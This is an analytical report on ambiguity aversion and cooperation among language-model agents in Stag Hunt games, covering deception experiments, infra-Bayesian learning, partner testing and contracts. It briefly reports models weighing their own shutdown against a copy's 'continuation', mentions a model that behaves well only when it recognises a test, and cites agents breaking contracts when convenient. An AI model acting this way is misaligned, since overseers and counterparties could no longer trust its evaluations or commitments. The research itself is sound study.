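In the main experiment, El Mir and colleagues put four different models in each group: Mixtral 8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3. They ran 20 five-round trials for each condition. In every round, each agent first sent the others a non-binding one-word message, then chose an action.

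In an earlier experiment with this game, the whole group never cooperated without messages but did so 96.7% of the time when each agent could send one word. The failure without messages is unsurprising. If each of an agent's three partners independently plays Stag or Hare with equal probability, all three play Stag one time in eight, which gives Stag an expected payoff of 1.25.

El Mir and colleagues then replaced one or two agents with a program that always sent the word "stag" and always played Hare. In another condition, a single deceiver played Hare only half the time. The table shows how often the remaining agents played Stag.

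| Condition | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deceiver | 98% | 91% | 86% | 86% | 85% |
| One deceiver | 98% | 43% | 43% | 27% | 38% |
| Two deceivers | 100% | 23% | 30% | 30% | 33% |
| One deceiver, Hare half the time | 97% | 62% | 50% | 48% | 48% |

Ordinary reasoning about expected payoffs predicts the drop after the first round, so the drop may not reflect caution. An agent that has seen one partner defect and expects it to defect again gives the joint run no chance of success, so it should play Hare under any of the decision rules in this report.

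Some agents kept playing Stag even when one player constantly deceived them, and this needs explaining. Mixtral and DeepSeek switched permanently to Hare in every trial, but Llama did so in 3 of 13 trials and Qwen in 2 of 15. Mixtral and DeepSeek earned an average of 2.42 a round, while Llama and Qwen earned 0.45. Always playing Hare would have earned 3. In the fifth round of one trial, Qwen wrote that a player had repeatedly hunted hare, but it took the others' friendly words as a possible sign of growing trust and played Stag again.

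When the deceiver played Hare only half the time, the other three agents could have averaged 5 a round by always playing Stag. But because the deceiver makes half of their attempts fail, Stag is the better choice for one of them only if the other two each cooperate at least 77% of the time. After the first round, they cooperated at most 62% of the time. The agents earned 2.37 a round, less than the 3 that Hare guarantees. Their doubts about one another therefore increased the loss the deceiver caused.

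El Mir and colleagues repeated the experiment with other models. GPT-4o played Hare in the first round, before anyone had defected, in 8 of 13 trials with one set of partners and 4 of 14 with another. In one trial, it wrote that differences in capitalisation between the partners' messages might indicate uncertainty, and that Hare was the safest choice. Playing Hare this early resembles ambiguity aversion more than playing it after a betrayal does, but GPT-4o might have expected someone to defect.

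### Telling agents that messages are hidden

El Mir and colleagues also limited which messages the agents could see, this time without a deceiver. In a ring, each agent sees messages only from its two neighbours. In a star, one central agent sees every message and the others see only the central agent's. Only some groups received prompts that described these limits. The table shows the share of rounds in which all four agents played Stag.

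| Messages each agent can see | Prompt describes visibility | Prompt does not |
|---|---|---|
| All messages | 70% | 100% |
| Ring | 5% | 100% |
| Star | 0% | 80% |

Agents in the silent ring lacked one partner's message but still cooperated every time. El Mir and colleagues conclude that cooperation collapses because agents know something is hidden, not because they lack the information. They conjecture that an agent aware of unseen partners starts to worry about their intentions. This would fit the theory, in which ambiguity depends on what an agent considers possible.

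The prompts differed in other ways, though. Those that described the limits also included an instruction to consider what unseen players might have said and the question "Is it safe to cooperate?" That question alone could suggest the safe action. The other prompts left out the number of players and removed hidden players from the record of earlier rounds. An agent in the silent ring could have thought that its group had only three members, all of whom had promised to cooperate.

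These differences matter. In the first row of the table, every agent saw every message, yet cooperation was 30 percentage points higher when the prompt did not mention visibility. Leaving out the number of players may explain much of this gap, because the baseline in the deception experiment, which used the standard prompt, reached only 77% cooperation.

El Mir and colleagues also argue that deception and restricted communication make each other worse, but their evidence is mixed. In a star network without a deceiver, agents played Stag 24% of the time. With a deceiver at the centre, the other agents played Stag 13% of the time. With an honest agent at the centre and a deceiver elsewhere, the rate was 28%, no lower than without a deceiver.

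### Reports and actions that the experimenter reverses

A group's success can also fall without its members becoming more cautious. *Be Careful Who You Trust* (Liu, Dalton and colleagues, 2026) separated lower success from greater caution using a Stag Hunt in which only some players need to cooperate. Stag yields 4 if enough players choose it and 0 otherwise, while Hare always yields 2. A player should therefore choose Stag if success is at least 50% likely.

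The researchers tested seven models, including GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Llama 3.1 8B, and each group consisted of copies of one model. The agents took turns, and each saw the reported choices of earlier speakers. For some agents, the software secretly reversed both the reported choice and the action that counted. If such an agent chose Stag, the others saw Hare with a made-up reason, and the game counted the choice as Hare.

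The number of players needed affects both the agents' decisions and the group's tolerance for reversals. The next table shows both effects for a group of five. The second and third columns show how likely each of an agent's four partners must be to cooperate for Stag to be worthwhile, and the last column shows how many reversals the group can tolerate if everyone chooses Stag.

| Players needed | Partners choose independently | Link unknown | Reversals the group can survive |
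|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.50 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.39 | 0.63 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0 |

Uncertainty about how partners' choices are linked matters most when only a few partners need to cooperate. If partners choose independently, someone will often still cooperate even when two or more defect, but that protection disappears if they might all defect at once.

Liu and colleagues give detailed results for five-player groups that needed three cooperators. With one reversed agent, enough players chose Stag in 97% of rounds, and the group succeeded just as often. With four reversed agents, enough players still chose Stag in 78% of rounds, but the group succeeded in only 12%. Most of the decline in success therefore came from the reversals. Across other group sizes and requirements, success could also fall sharply once the number of reversals reached the most a group could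 tolerate if every player chose Stag, particularly when the game needed more cooperators.

Agents whose choices were not reversed became somewhat less willing to play Stag as reversals increased, but many still played it too often. They earned an average of 1.70 with three reversed agents and 1.44 with four, less than the 2 that Hare guarantees. The prompt may have contributed, because it told them to help the group reach the best equilibrium, whereas the prompt in El Mir and colleagues' experiment told each agent to maximise its own score.

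Liu and colleagues compared the agents' choices with a simple rule. The rule uses the share of Stag reports so far in the round as the probability that each other player will report Stag, then selects the action with the higher expected payoff. It includes no ambiguity aversion, yet it matched 83% of choices overall and 62% of those by Llama 3.1 8B. The comparison leaves out the first speaker in each round, who has no reports to go on and so faces the most uncertainty. A mildly cautious rule would also give the same choice whenever the reports clearly favoured one action.

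### Who the partner is

A model may also cooperate because it cares about its partner. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (Perrault and Wilder, 2026) studied this with three newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM 5.3 and Claude Fable 5.1. Each model acted as an agent that had to earn credits to pay for its own computing and would be shut down if its balance fell below zero. The agent chose between packages that set the tasks and pay for both the agent and another model.

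The other model made no decision that could affect the outcome, so this was not a Stag Hunt and the agent had no reason to fear defection. But the agents' choices changed with how Perrault and Wilder described the other model. GPT-5.6 Sol valued the other model's credits as highly as its own if the prompt called that model its "continuation" or its "fork", or said the two had similar goals. It valued other partners' credits less. It became more generous if it expected future partners to see its decisions.

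GPT-5.6 Sol often accepted being shut down to give a copy 10,000 extra credits when the copy was called its "continuation", but almost never when it was called a "fork", even though both words referred to the same kind of copy and the descriptions were otherwise identical. GLM 5.3 behaved much like GPT-5.6 Sol overall. Claude Fable 5.1 valued almost every partner's credits as highly as its own, whether or not anyone would see its decision. The main exception was a partner that spent its spare credits on video games. Claude Fable 5.1 was more willing to let the system shut that partner down.

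Concern for a partner changes the Stag Hunt in the same way as pooling profits. If the retailer's agent valued the manufacturer's payoff as highly as its own, its threshold would fall from 0.4 to 0.2. An experiment that makes a partner more familiar may therefore increase cooperation by making the agent more concerned for the partner, even if the agent's attitude to ambiguity has no effect.

### Why Hare does not reveal the motive

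A language-model agent, like a person, may play Hare because it is averse to ambiguity, averse to risk or pessimistic about its partner. None of the language-model experiments described here distinguishes between these explanations.

Adding a statement about risk alone to a prompt can lead a model to hunt a hare instead of a stag. In *LLMs as Policy-Agnostic Teammates*, Justus and Baber (2025) asked Llama and Mixtral models to choose a target in a Stag Hunt on a grid. Catching the stag with a partner earned 5 points and catching a hare earned 1. The prompt gave each hunter's distance from the animals. In an example from the paper, the model chose Stag, but switched to Hare when the researchers added the sentence "You are risk averse" and kept the distances and payoffs the same.

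A model may also choose Hare because of an association learned from its training data. The Stag Hunt appears in many textbooks and articles, which commonly describe Hare as the safe choice, and a model could repeat that choice without comparing payoffs or forming any belief about its partner. The Cooperative AI Foundation's warning about classic games in training data applies especially to the Stag Hunt, because the usual names of its actions nearly reveal the expected answer.

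The reasons that models write down don't establish which motive explains their choices. Perrault and Wilder compared changes in models' behaviour with the models' written explanations, and found several cases in which a change to the prompt altered what a model did but the model didn't mention the change. A model that calls Hare "safe" could also have any of the motives described above.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

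A test with a computer partner, like the one outlined for people, would also suit language models. Suppose that an agent can take a safe payoff of 4 or join a venture that pays 10 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. Its partner is a simple program, so the agent has no reason to care about the partner's payoff. The experiment has four versions:

- In version A, the program plays Stag in exactly 50% of games, and the venture succeeds when it does.
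- In version B, the agent knows only that this rate is between 20% and 80%.
- Version C uses the same range, but the venture succeeds when the program plays Hare.
- Version D is the same as A, except that a successful venture pays 30.

The table shows what each explanation predicts. When the rate is unclear, the pessimist acts as if the program played Stag 30% of the time. The risk-averse agent values each payoff at its square root, and the ambiguity-averse agent uses maxmin.

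| Explanation | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected payoff, even odds | Venture | Venture | Venture | Venture |
| Pessimism about the partner | Venture | Safe | Venture | Venture |
| Risk aversion | Safe | Safe | Safe | Venture |
| Ambiguity aversion | Venture | Safe | Safe | Venture |
| Imitation of textbooks | Safe | Safe | Unclear | Safe |

Version C distinguishes pessimism from ambiguity aversion. An agent that expects the program to play Hare should be willing to bet on it, while an ambiguity-averse agent avoids betting either way, as Ellsberg's subjects avoided betting on either colour in the unknown urn. The researcher should set the program's rate before choosing between B and C, and tell the agent so. Otherwise, the agent might reasonably suspect that the researcher chose the rate to make it lose.

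Because an agent can be averse to both risk and ambiguity, the researcher would first raise the known rate until the agent joined the venture, and then replace that rate with a range centred on it. Varying the width of the range would show how strong the ambiguity aversion is. To test whether having a partner makes a difference, the researcher would replace the program with a lottery at the same odds, a method already used with people.

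Experiments should vary the wording as much as the odds. El Mir and colleagues ran their models at a setting that makes answers nearly deterministic, so repeating the same prompt 20 times adds little information about other prompts. Affonso instead replaced the names of the actions with random letters and changed their order. Running each version with both neutral labels and the familiar story of the hunters would help detect imitation. If a model joined the venture under neutral labels but chose Hare in the story at the same odds and payoffs, the story would have caused the difference.

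Qwen3-4B would be a good first model to test, because it is nearly neutral towards known risks but strongly prefers known odds to unknown ones. If it joined the venture in A but refused in both B and C, its ambiguity aversion would extend to a game with a partner.

A researcher could use the same method to test groups by telling the agent, in the four-player game, that each of three programs plays Stag 70% of the time. In one version, the researcher would add that the programs choose independently, which makes Stag worth 3.43. In the other, the researcher would say only that their choices may be linked in some unknown way. An agent that played Stag in the first version and Hare in the second would be responding to the unknown link, since the odds for each partner are the same in both. To check that the agent was not assuming an unfavourable link, the researcher could also offer it a bet that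 pays if at least one program plays Hare.

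## Should an agent in this position be averse to ambiguity?

If such an experiment found the retailer's agent to be averse to ambiguity, the retailer would still have to decide whether to keep this trait or train it away. If the agent applies maxmin to its range of 0.3 to 0.9, it plays Hare and earns 4. The table shows how playing Hare instead of Stag changes each company's expected payoff, depending on how likely the manufacturer's agent really is to cooperate.

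| True probability | Change for the retailer | Change for the manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | +1 | -3 |
| 0.4 | 0 | -4 |
| 0.6 | -2 | -6 |
| 0.9 | -5 | -9 |

If the true probability is 0.6, the retailer gives up an expected gain of 2 to avoid an expected shortfall of 1 that would arise only at 0.3. The manufacturer also loses, because its agent is alone whenever it prepares for the joint run. Even at 0.3, the two companies together lose 2. If both agents are this cautious, each company earns 4 when it could have earned 10.

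### Protection against exploitation

One argument for accepting this loss is that Hare yields 4 however wrong the agent is about its partner. This matters most when somebody can influence the odds. If a retailer uses the same agent in thousands of negotiations, outsiders can learn when the agent plays Stag. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) criticize ambiguity aversion in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, but they accept that it is a rational response to an opponent who can manipulate the odds. They suspect that people in Ellsberg's experiment apply a habit from such situations to an urn that nobody is manipulating.

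In the joint production run, though, a manufacturer that lets the retailer down earns 4 instead of 10, so maxmin guards against a partner that would harm its own owner. The argument better suits a manufacturer that would profit from letting the retailer down.

A second argument for caution is that a cautious agent does not invent probabilities. *The evolution of ambiguous beliefs* (Galeazzi and Rich, 2025) describes a buyer who asks two equally experienced friends how often a black-market seller delivers after taking the money. One says half the time and the other says 90%. The buyer can't tell whose experience his own will resemble, so a range seems to reflect his evidence better than the midpoint does. Some philosophers reply that a range does not maximise expected accuracy on the usual measures, but the result is different on other measures.

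Even if the agent should have a range, it need not respond with maxmin, since minimax regret leads to Stag on the same range.

The choice of range also largely determines what a maxmin agent does. If the retailer's designers raise the lowest probability from 0.39 to 0.41, the agent switches from Hare to Stag. If they add a type of partner that never cooperates, however far-fetched, the lowest probability falls to zero. An agent with a single estimate of 0.6 could give the new type a weight of 5%, which would lower its estimate only to 0.57. Both agents depend on their designers' judgement, but the maxmin agent's designers can't specify that one type is much less plausible than another.

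### Partners too complex to model

A third argument for caution is that an agent may be unable to learn to predict its partner. A Bayesian agent starts with a list of hypotheses, gives each a probability and revises these probabilities as it observes its partner. It can learn to predict the partner only if the partner's true behaviour is on the list. *Infra-Bayesian haggling*, an essay on learning in repeated games, explains that an agent can't represent everything a partner as complex as itself might do, so its list may omit the partner's actual behaviour. Game theorists call this the grain-of-truth problem.

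For example, suppose the retailer's agent considers only two hypotheses, that the manufacturer's agent cooperates 90% of the time or 30% of the time, and initially gives them equal weight. In fact, its partner plays Hare once and then copies the retailer's agent's previous move. The retailer's agent plays Stag, Hare and Stag in the first three rounds, then Hare in every later round. Its partner copies these moves, so the retailer's agent becomes more and more certain that its partner is the 30% type. If it had kept playing Stag, it would have earned 10 in every round after the first.

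Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning for agents in this position. Vanessa Kosoy, who developed it with Alex Appel, told the podcast AXRP (2021) that it addresses cases where none of the learner's hypotheses describes the real world. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can describe some features of the environment and leave others open. The agent judges each policy by its worst result across the possibilities the hypothesis leaves open.

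The theory still uses probabilities where the agent has them. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes classical mixtures, which an agent averages, from Knightian mixtures, which it judges by the worst case. Suppose the retailer knows that half of all manufacturers use an agent that cooperates 90% of the time, and knows nothing about the other half. The chance of cooperation is at least 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, so even the worst case justifies Stag.

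Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first working agent of this kind and report that it had lower worst-case regret than classical learners. But their agent handles only problems whose state never changes, which excludes a partner that remembers earlier rounds. *Infra-Bayesian decision-estimation theory* reports more general limits on the regret of such learners, though these are slightly looser than those for classical learners.

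Bayesians have a different answer to the grain-of-truth problem. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) constructs a class of strategies rich enough to include the behaviour of other players who reason the same way. Some of these strategies converge to an approximate equilibrium even when the players don't know the game. They are "limit-computable", which means a program can approximate them ever more closely, but there may be no way to tell when its answer is final. *Infra-Bayesian haggling* objects that an earlier version of this approach requires all the agents to choose the same solution from an enormous number of them. Convergence to equilibrium would not guarantee cooperation either, because mutual Hare is also an equilibrium.

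### How infra-Bayesian agents might haggle

Worst-case reasoning alone would not have helped the retailer's agent with the partner that copies its moves, because a maxmin agent would have played Hare from the start. *Infra-Bayesian haggling*, which develops an idea of Kosoy's, combines worst-case reasoning with a search for better outcomes.

Two agents play the same game indefinitely and care about their long-run average payoff. Each knows its own payoffs but not necessarily its partner's. Each has a finite list of hypotheses about its partner and gives every hypothesis a prior weight. A hypothesis specifies which moves the partner might make in each situation, without assigning them probabilities. One hypothesis, called "top", allows the partner to do anything, so no observation can contradict it.

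Each agent then repeats these steps:

1. It discards every hypothesis that its observations have contradicted.
2. It works out the average payoff it could guarantee itself under each remaining hypothesis, and keeps those with the highest.
3. It picks one of these at random, in proportion to their prior weights.
4. It finds the best policy under that hypothesis.
5. It follows this policy until the partner makes a move that the hypothesis rules out, then returns to the first step.

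The agent is therefore pessimistic within each hypothesis but optimistic in choosing which one to try. In the joint production run, the agent can guarantee itself only 4 under "top", by always playing Hare. It can guarantee about 10 in the long run under the hypothesis that the partner copies its previous move, so it tries that hypothesis first.

Two agents that both learn like this need a way to start cooperating at the same time. The essay proposes "password" hypotheses. For example, an agent might hypothesize that if it plays Hare, Stag, Hare, its partner will then play Stag for as long as the agent does. To test this, the agent plays the sequence and then Stag. If its partner responds with Hare, the agent discards the hypothesis and tries another. The two agents' passwords can differ. If they finish them at the same time, each sees the other play Stag, so neither hypothesis fails and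 they keep cooperating.

The essay conjectures that as agents' hypotheses become more complex, the agents become almost certain to reach the best outcome in games like the Stag Hunt, where one outcome is best for everyone. This requires password hypotheses to keep at least a fixed share of the prior weight, and the passwords to vary enough in length. The informal argument is that the number of passwords grows much faster than the number of ways the agents can be out of step. For example, there are about a million Stag-Hare sequences of length 20, but if a tenth of the prior weight is on passwords, the essay's formula gives two agents only (20/0.1)² = 40,000 relative positions. They should therefore finish together before they run out of passwords.

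The essay proves only that if one of an agent's hypotheses is true, a sufficiently patient agent's average payoff will come arbitrarily close to what that hypothesis guarantees, or exceed it. Since "top" is always true, the retailer is sure of an average payoff of nearly 4 in the long run, but it could have had 4 from the start by playing Hare.

The long run may also mean a very large number of rounds. For an agent that cares about roughly T rounds, the proof limits the average loss per round to 3HN²R/T, where H is the number of hypotheses, N is the largest number of situations that any of them distinguishes, and R is the range of payoffs. With 100 hypotheses, five situations and payoffs from 0 to 10, the limit is 75,000/T. The retailer would need 75,000 rounds to be sure of losing no more than 1 per round on average. Few companies will arrange that many joint production runs, though actual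 learning might be much faster.

The result also assumes that hypotheses contain no probabilities, so a partner that usually cooperates but sometimes doesn't will eventually contradict every useful hypothesis. Suppose the manufacturer's agent cooperates at random 90% of the time. The retailer's agent will eventually discard every hypothesis that guarantees more than 4 and settle on Hare, although Stag would earn 9. The essay gives extending the method to hypotheses with probabilities as a goal for future work.

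The agents must also be able to recover from failed attempts. A partner that never cooperates again after one defection breaks this assumption, as would suppliers who refuse to take the retailer back after it cancels their orders. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* describes irreversible mistakes as a big open problem for both kinds of learning theory.

The essay predicts that in other games agents will begin by demanding too much, so it calls the process haggling. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, both agents first try to exploit each other, fail, and gradually lower their demands. Similar agents may end up cooperating, but if one lowers its demands much faster, both may end up defecting. For two-player games in general, the essay conjectures that either play settles near an outcome that neither player can improve on without harming the other, or one player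 gets only what it could guarantee itself and the other responds as well as it can. Mutual Hare in the Stag Hunt is an example of the second case.

With three players, two can settle on a deal that is worse for all three than another they could have reached. In one example, Alice and Bob each lower their demands from 3 to 2 and stop there. Charlie gets nothing, although the three could have received 3, 3 and 1.

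If the conjecture for the Stag Hunt is right, the agents cooperate because they test promising hypotheses first. The worst-case rule protects them if every such hypothesis fails. This supports combining caution with experiment in long relationships, but it doesn't support playing Hare when the agents meet only once.

### Plans that new information upsets

Al-Najjar and Weinstein show that cautious agents can also have problems when they learn something before they act. In one version of their example, an urn holds 40 black balls and 80 that are red or yellow in unknown proportion. A person wins 10 if the ball drawn is yellow. If it isn't, she learns this and then bets on black or red, again for 10.

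Before the draw, a maxmin player plans to bet on red. That plan is worth 6.67, because she wins with any of the 80 red or yellow balls. A plan to bet on black is worth only 3.33, because there may be no yellow balls. But once she learns that the ball isn't yellow, she prefers black, because it has a chance of at least one in three, while red may have none.

If she doesn't foresee this change, she may pay a small fee for the chance to carry out her plan, then abandon it and end up with a bet she could have had without the fee. If she does foresee it, she would give up to 3.33 to commit to red without learning whether the ball is yellow.

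She could instead stick to her plan and bet on red. But if yellow had paid nothing, she would have planned to bet on black. Her choice between black and red would then depend on a prize she can no longer win. Al-Najjar and Weinstein regard this as the same mistake as letting a sunk cost affect a decision.

Infra-Bayesian agents stick to their plan because, as Aryal and colleagues explain, when an observation rules out some outcomes, the agent keeps a record of what those outcomes would have been worth. In the urn example, it adds the value of a possible yellow ball to both bets, so it still prefers red. This prevents the reversal, but it also makes the agent's later choices depend on payoffs it can no longer receive.

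The same problem can arise when the retailer's agent checks a partner. Suppose it knows that exactly half of all manufacturers' agents cooperate, so Stag is worth 5. It can also open a file that marks the partner A or B. Half of the agents are marked A and half B, but the retailer's agent has no idea which mark the cooperative ones tend to have. As with the coloured light in Kajii and Ui's example, seeing either mark widens its belief set, in this case from one half to the full range from 0 to 1, so it plays Hare and earns 4. If it foresees this, it will give up as much as 1 in payoff to keep the file closed. A Bayesian agent that thought A and B equally likely to be the mark of the cooperative agents would ignore the mark and play Stag.

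In *Two out of three ain't bad*, Siniscalchi argues that such behaviour doesn't discredit ambiguity aversion, and attributes it to basic trade-offs that arise naturally when probabilities are unknown. A person who prefers not to receive information may be avoiding a change of mind that she can foresee. But a developer can choose an AI agent's decision rule, and a rule that makes checking a partner harmful is a poor choice if the agent will often be able to check. The objection doesn't apply when an agent meets a partner once and can learn nothing beforehand.

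### Would cautious agents do better than others?

Galeazzi and Rich ask which decision rules succeed, rather than which are consistent. They simulated a population of agents on a 20-by-20 grid with a different game in each cell. Payoffs were random numbers from 0 to 100, and each game had a random set of beliefs about the opponent. Some agents applied maxmin to the whole set, and others minimised their maximum regret. Expected-utility agents each drew one belief from the set at random. The population also included altruists, who maximised the sum of both players' payoffs, and agents that acted at random.

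After every 50 rounds, the simulation replaced the worst-performing 10% of agents with new ones. Each type's share of the new agents depended on its total payoff. Galeazzi and Rich ran each version 100 times, for up to 500 generations, with three, five or seven actions.

Expected-utility agents usually won when agents faced chance events instead of opponents and had five or seven actions. They were also the strongest type in games overall, though less clearly. But in coordination games, where the best reply to any action is the same action, maxmin agents or regret minimisers always took over.

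Agents with the same rule and belief set always choose the same action, while expected-utility agents with different beliefs often fail to coordinate. This may explain some of the cautious types' success, but probably not all of it. When Galeazzi and Rich gave all expected-utility agents the same belief in each game, these agents still rarely survived. They often coordinated on a worse outcome because their randomly chosen belief favored it. The cautious types also did well when each had a slightly different belief set.

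Cautious agents can succeed in these simulations and still miss the best outcome, as Galeazzi and Rich's own Stag Hunt example shows. Each player gets 3 if both play Stag, 2 for playing Hare, and 0 for playing Stag alone, and the agents know nothing about each other. Maxmin agents and regret minimisers both play Hare. If each type makes up a third of the population, at least two-thirds of players choose Hare, so an expected-utility agent that plays Stag gets less than 1 on average. The cautious types get 2, which is more than that agent gets but less than the 3 everyone would get if all played Stag.

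The joint production run gives a different result because its threshold is lower. Suppose again that the agents know nothing about each other and are split equally among the three types. Maxmin agents play Hare and regret minimisers play Stag. If the expected-utility agents' beliefs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, 60% of them play Stag. That means 53% of the population plays Stag, so Stag earns 5.3 and Hare earns 4. The regret minimisers would spread and eventually earn 10 each, while the maxmin agents would die out.

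The expected-utility agents in the simulations are also weak competitors, because their beliefs are arbitrary and they never learn how others play. Galeazzi and Rich leave agents that learn from experience to future work. Their results favour acting on the whole belief set over acting on a number picked from it at random, but a company would have little reason to build an agent that picked at random.

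### Caution from ordinary probabilities

A Bayesian agent can also be cautious, if betrayal is likely enough or harmful enough. With payoffs of 10, 4 and 0, an agent that puts the chance of cooperation at 0.6 plays Stag. If cancelling its other suppliers would do the retailer lasting damage, so that playing Stag alone yields -10 instead of 0, the chance of cooperation needed to justify Stag rises from 0.4 to 14/20 = 0.7, and the same agent plays Hare. It would do so for any payoff from playing Stag alone below -5.

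Suspicion can have the same effect. Suppose the retailer's agent considers the manufacturer equally likely to have chosen either objective, but then receives an unexpected proposal for a joint run. If agents with the short-term objective are five times as likely to send such proposals to strangers, the chance that the manufacturer's agent has the long-term objective falls from 1/2 to 1/6. The chance of cooperation falls to 0.4, which is exactly the threshold, so the retailer's agent should refuse if it is any more suspicious than this.

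A defender of ambiguity aversion can object that the agent doesn't know this ratio any better than it knew the original probability. But the agent only has to judge whether the short-term agents are more or less than five times as likely to make the offer. If the ratio could be anywhere from 1 to 10, the chance of cooperation is between about 0.35 and 0.6. A maxmin agent then refuses, even if nearly all of its evidence points to a ratio of 2. A Bayesian agent can give that evidence more weight and accept, but it may lose money if its estimate is badly wrong.

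## What can take the place of verifying a partner's goals?

The retailer can avoid much of this dispute by changing the situation its agent faces. A maxmin agent values Stag at 1 less than Hare if the lowest probability of cooperation is 0.3, and at 4 less under total ignorance. Closing this gap makes Stag the better action at every probability in the belief set, so an agent that maximises expected payoff or minimises regret will also play Stag. The retailer can close it without learning the goals of the manufacturer's agent, by raising either the lowest probability that this agent cooperates or the payoff from playing Stag alone.

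### Checks that sometimes fail

Suppose the retailer's agent can test each prospective partner. Some partners always play Stag, and these always pass. The others always play Hare, and the test catches only some of them. If b is the share of unwilling partners and the test misses a fraction m of them, the probability that a partner that passed is willing is

(1 - b)/[(1 - b) + bm]

If the retailer's agent knows only that b is at most 0.9, the lowest probability of cooperation before the test is 0.1. After a pass, that probability reaches 0.4 only if m is at most 1/6, so the test must catch at least five in six unwilling partners. The required catch rate rises quickly as the upper bound on b increases.

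| Largest possible share of unwilling partners | Share of them the test must catch |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0% |
| 70% | 36% |
| 90% | 83% |
| 99% | 98.5% |
| 100% | 100% |

If the agent can't rule out that every partner is unwilling, no imperfect test helps. When an agent updates each probability in its set separately, a pass leaves that possibility open, because the test may have missed an unwilling partner. The lowest probability of cooperation therefore stays at zero. Only a test that never misses an unwilling partner would eliminate this possibility, because no unwilling partner could pass it.

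The other updating rule that Kajii and Ui considered goes to the opposite extreme. It keeps only the probabilities under which the observation was most likely. A pass is most likely if all partners are willing, so the agent would fully trust any partner that passed, even if the test caught only one unwilling partner in a hundred. The retailer would do better to look for evidence that some partners are willing. Records showing that at least one in a hundred is willing would be enough to make a very good test useful.

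Several weak tests can replace a strong one if they fail independently. Three such tests that each miss half of the unwilling partners together catch seven-eighths of them. If the same trick defeats all three, they catch only half, and a maxmin agent that doesn't know how the failures are linked has to assume this worst case. A model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test has such a trick. The Cooperative AI Foundation suggests examining one property at a time in many different tasks, for example whether an agent keeps commitments even when doing so leaves it worse off. It expects at least some of these tasks to be harder to recognise as tests.

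Owners may refuse tests that expose their secrets. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot that reduced this problem. The auditor AVERI tested Google's model Gemini on questions that Google never saw, while Google kept the model's weights hidden from AVERI. The method relied partly on hardware attestation, in which a chip certifies what code it is running. AVERI gave Google its findings in confidence, and nobody published a safety score. A manufacturer might let an auditor test its agent in a similar way without revealing the agent's prompt. However, the pilot still required some trust in Google.

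### Paying an agent that cooperates alone

Compensation can work even if the retailer's agent knows nothing about its partner. Under total ignorance, the worst payoff from Stag must equal the payoff from Hare, so an agent that plays Stag alone must receive 4. If the lowest probability of cooperation is L, a payment of D is enough when

10L + D(1 - L) ≥ 4

With L = 0.3, D must be at least 1/0.7, or about 1.43. Even rough information about the partner therefore cuts the necessary payment by almost two-thirds.

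If the manufacturer makes the payment, its incentives change too. Suppose it would earn 12 by stranding the retailer and raising its price, but 10 from the joint run. Paying 4 would reduce the 12 to 8, so it would do better by cooperating. If an insurer paid instead, the retailer would be equally well protected, but the manufacturer would still gain by stranding it.

Both companies could protect themselves by each leaving a deposit of 4 with a third party. If only one company prepares for the run, it receives the other's deposit.

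| Own action | Partner plays Stag | Partner plays Hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 10 | 4 |
| Hare | 0 | 4 |

Stag is now at least as good as Hare whatever the partner does. If an agent can't randomise, a deposit of just over 2 would be enough to make Stag the maxmin choice, because the lowest payoff would be just over 2 for Stag and just under 2 for Hare. But a maxmin agent that knew nothing about its partner would never agree to the smaller deposit, since it can guarantee itself 4 by refusing. With a deposit of 4, it loses nothing by agreeing.

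A deposit is safer than a promise to pay later. If the retailer's agent knows nothing about its partner and thinks it may have only an even chance of collecting the money, it needs a promise of 8. *A Protocol for Trustless Verification Under Uncertainty* (Shi and Joo, 2025) proposes that agents put up collateral when they take on tasks. Anyone who doubts a result can stake money to have it verified, and an agent that got it wrong loses collateral. This suits tasks whose results outsiders can check. A verifier could easily tell whether goods arrived, but might struggle to tell whether the manufacturer kept its line free.

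Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) tested contracts between language-model agents in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*. In their game, two agents cross a board of mostly red and blue squares and give up a chip of the matching colour for each move. One agent starts with no blue chips and the other with no red ones, so on many boards they need each other's help. In one version, an agent can promise to provide chips for its partner's later moves and then fail to do so. In others, the agents negotiate a contract before they start, and software enforces it. Under one type of contract, an agent immediately scores zero if it can't hand over a chip it owes.

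Wyse and colleagues report that such contracts can improve cooperation more than ordinary trading does. However, each model played only against a copy of itself, and another language model recorded or interpreted what the agents had agreed. Two real companies would need a judge they both trusted.

A signed contract offers little protection if breaking it has no consequences. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) found that current language-model agents broke contracts when it was convenient and failed to provide for contingencies the contracts could have covered. The paper concludes that agents will need institutional incentives to comply, because both they and their owners may otherwise profit from defecting.

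### Messages, small stakes and a track record

A message that has no direct effect on payoffs need not narrow the belief set. If the manufacturer's agent would promise to reserve the line under either objective, the promise leaves the range at 0.3 to 0.9. An agent that intends to play Hare earns 4 whatever the retailer does, so it has no reason to be truthful even if it can't profit from stranding the retailer. A promise can still help two agents that already expect each other to keep promises, as in El Mir and colleagues' experiment before the researchers added a deceiver.

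A costly message can narrow the set if a partner unwilling to cooperate would find it too expensive to send. The Cooperative AI Foundation lists costly signals and giving up options among the ways an agent might communicate credibly. Suppose the manufacturer would earn 7 by stranding the retailer, which is 3 more than it would earn from ordinary business, while cooperating would earn it 6 more. If its agent first spends 4 on materials that it can use only in the joint run, stranding the retailer would leave the manufacturer 1 worse off than ordinary business. To infer from this purchase that the manufacturer's agent plans to cooperate, the retailer's agent must know roughly what the manufacturer would earn.

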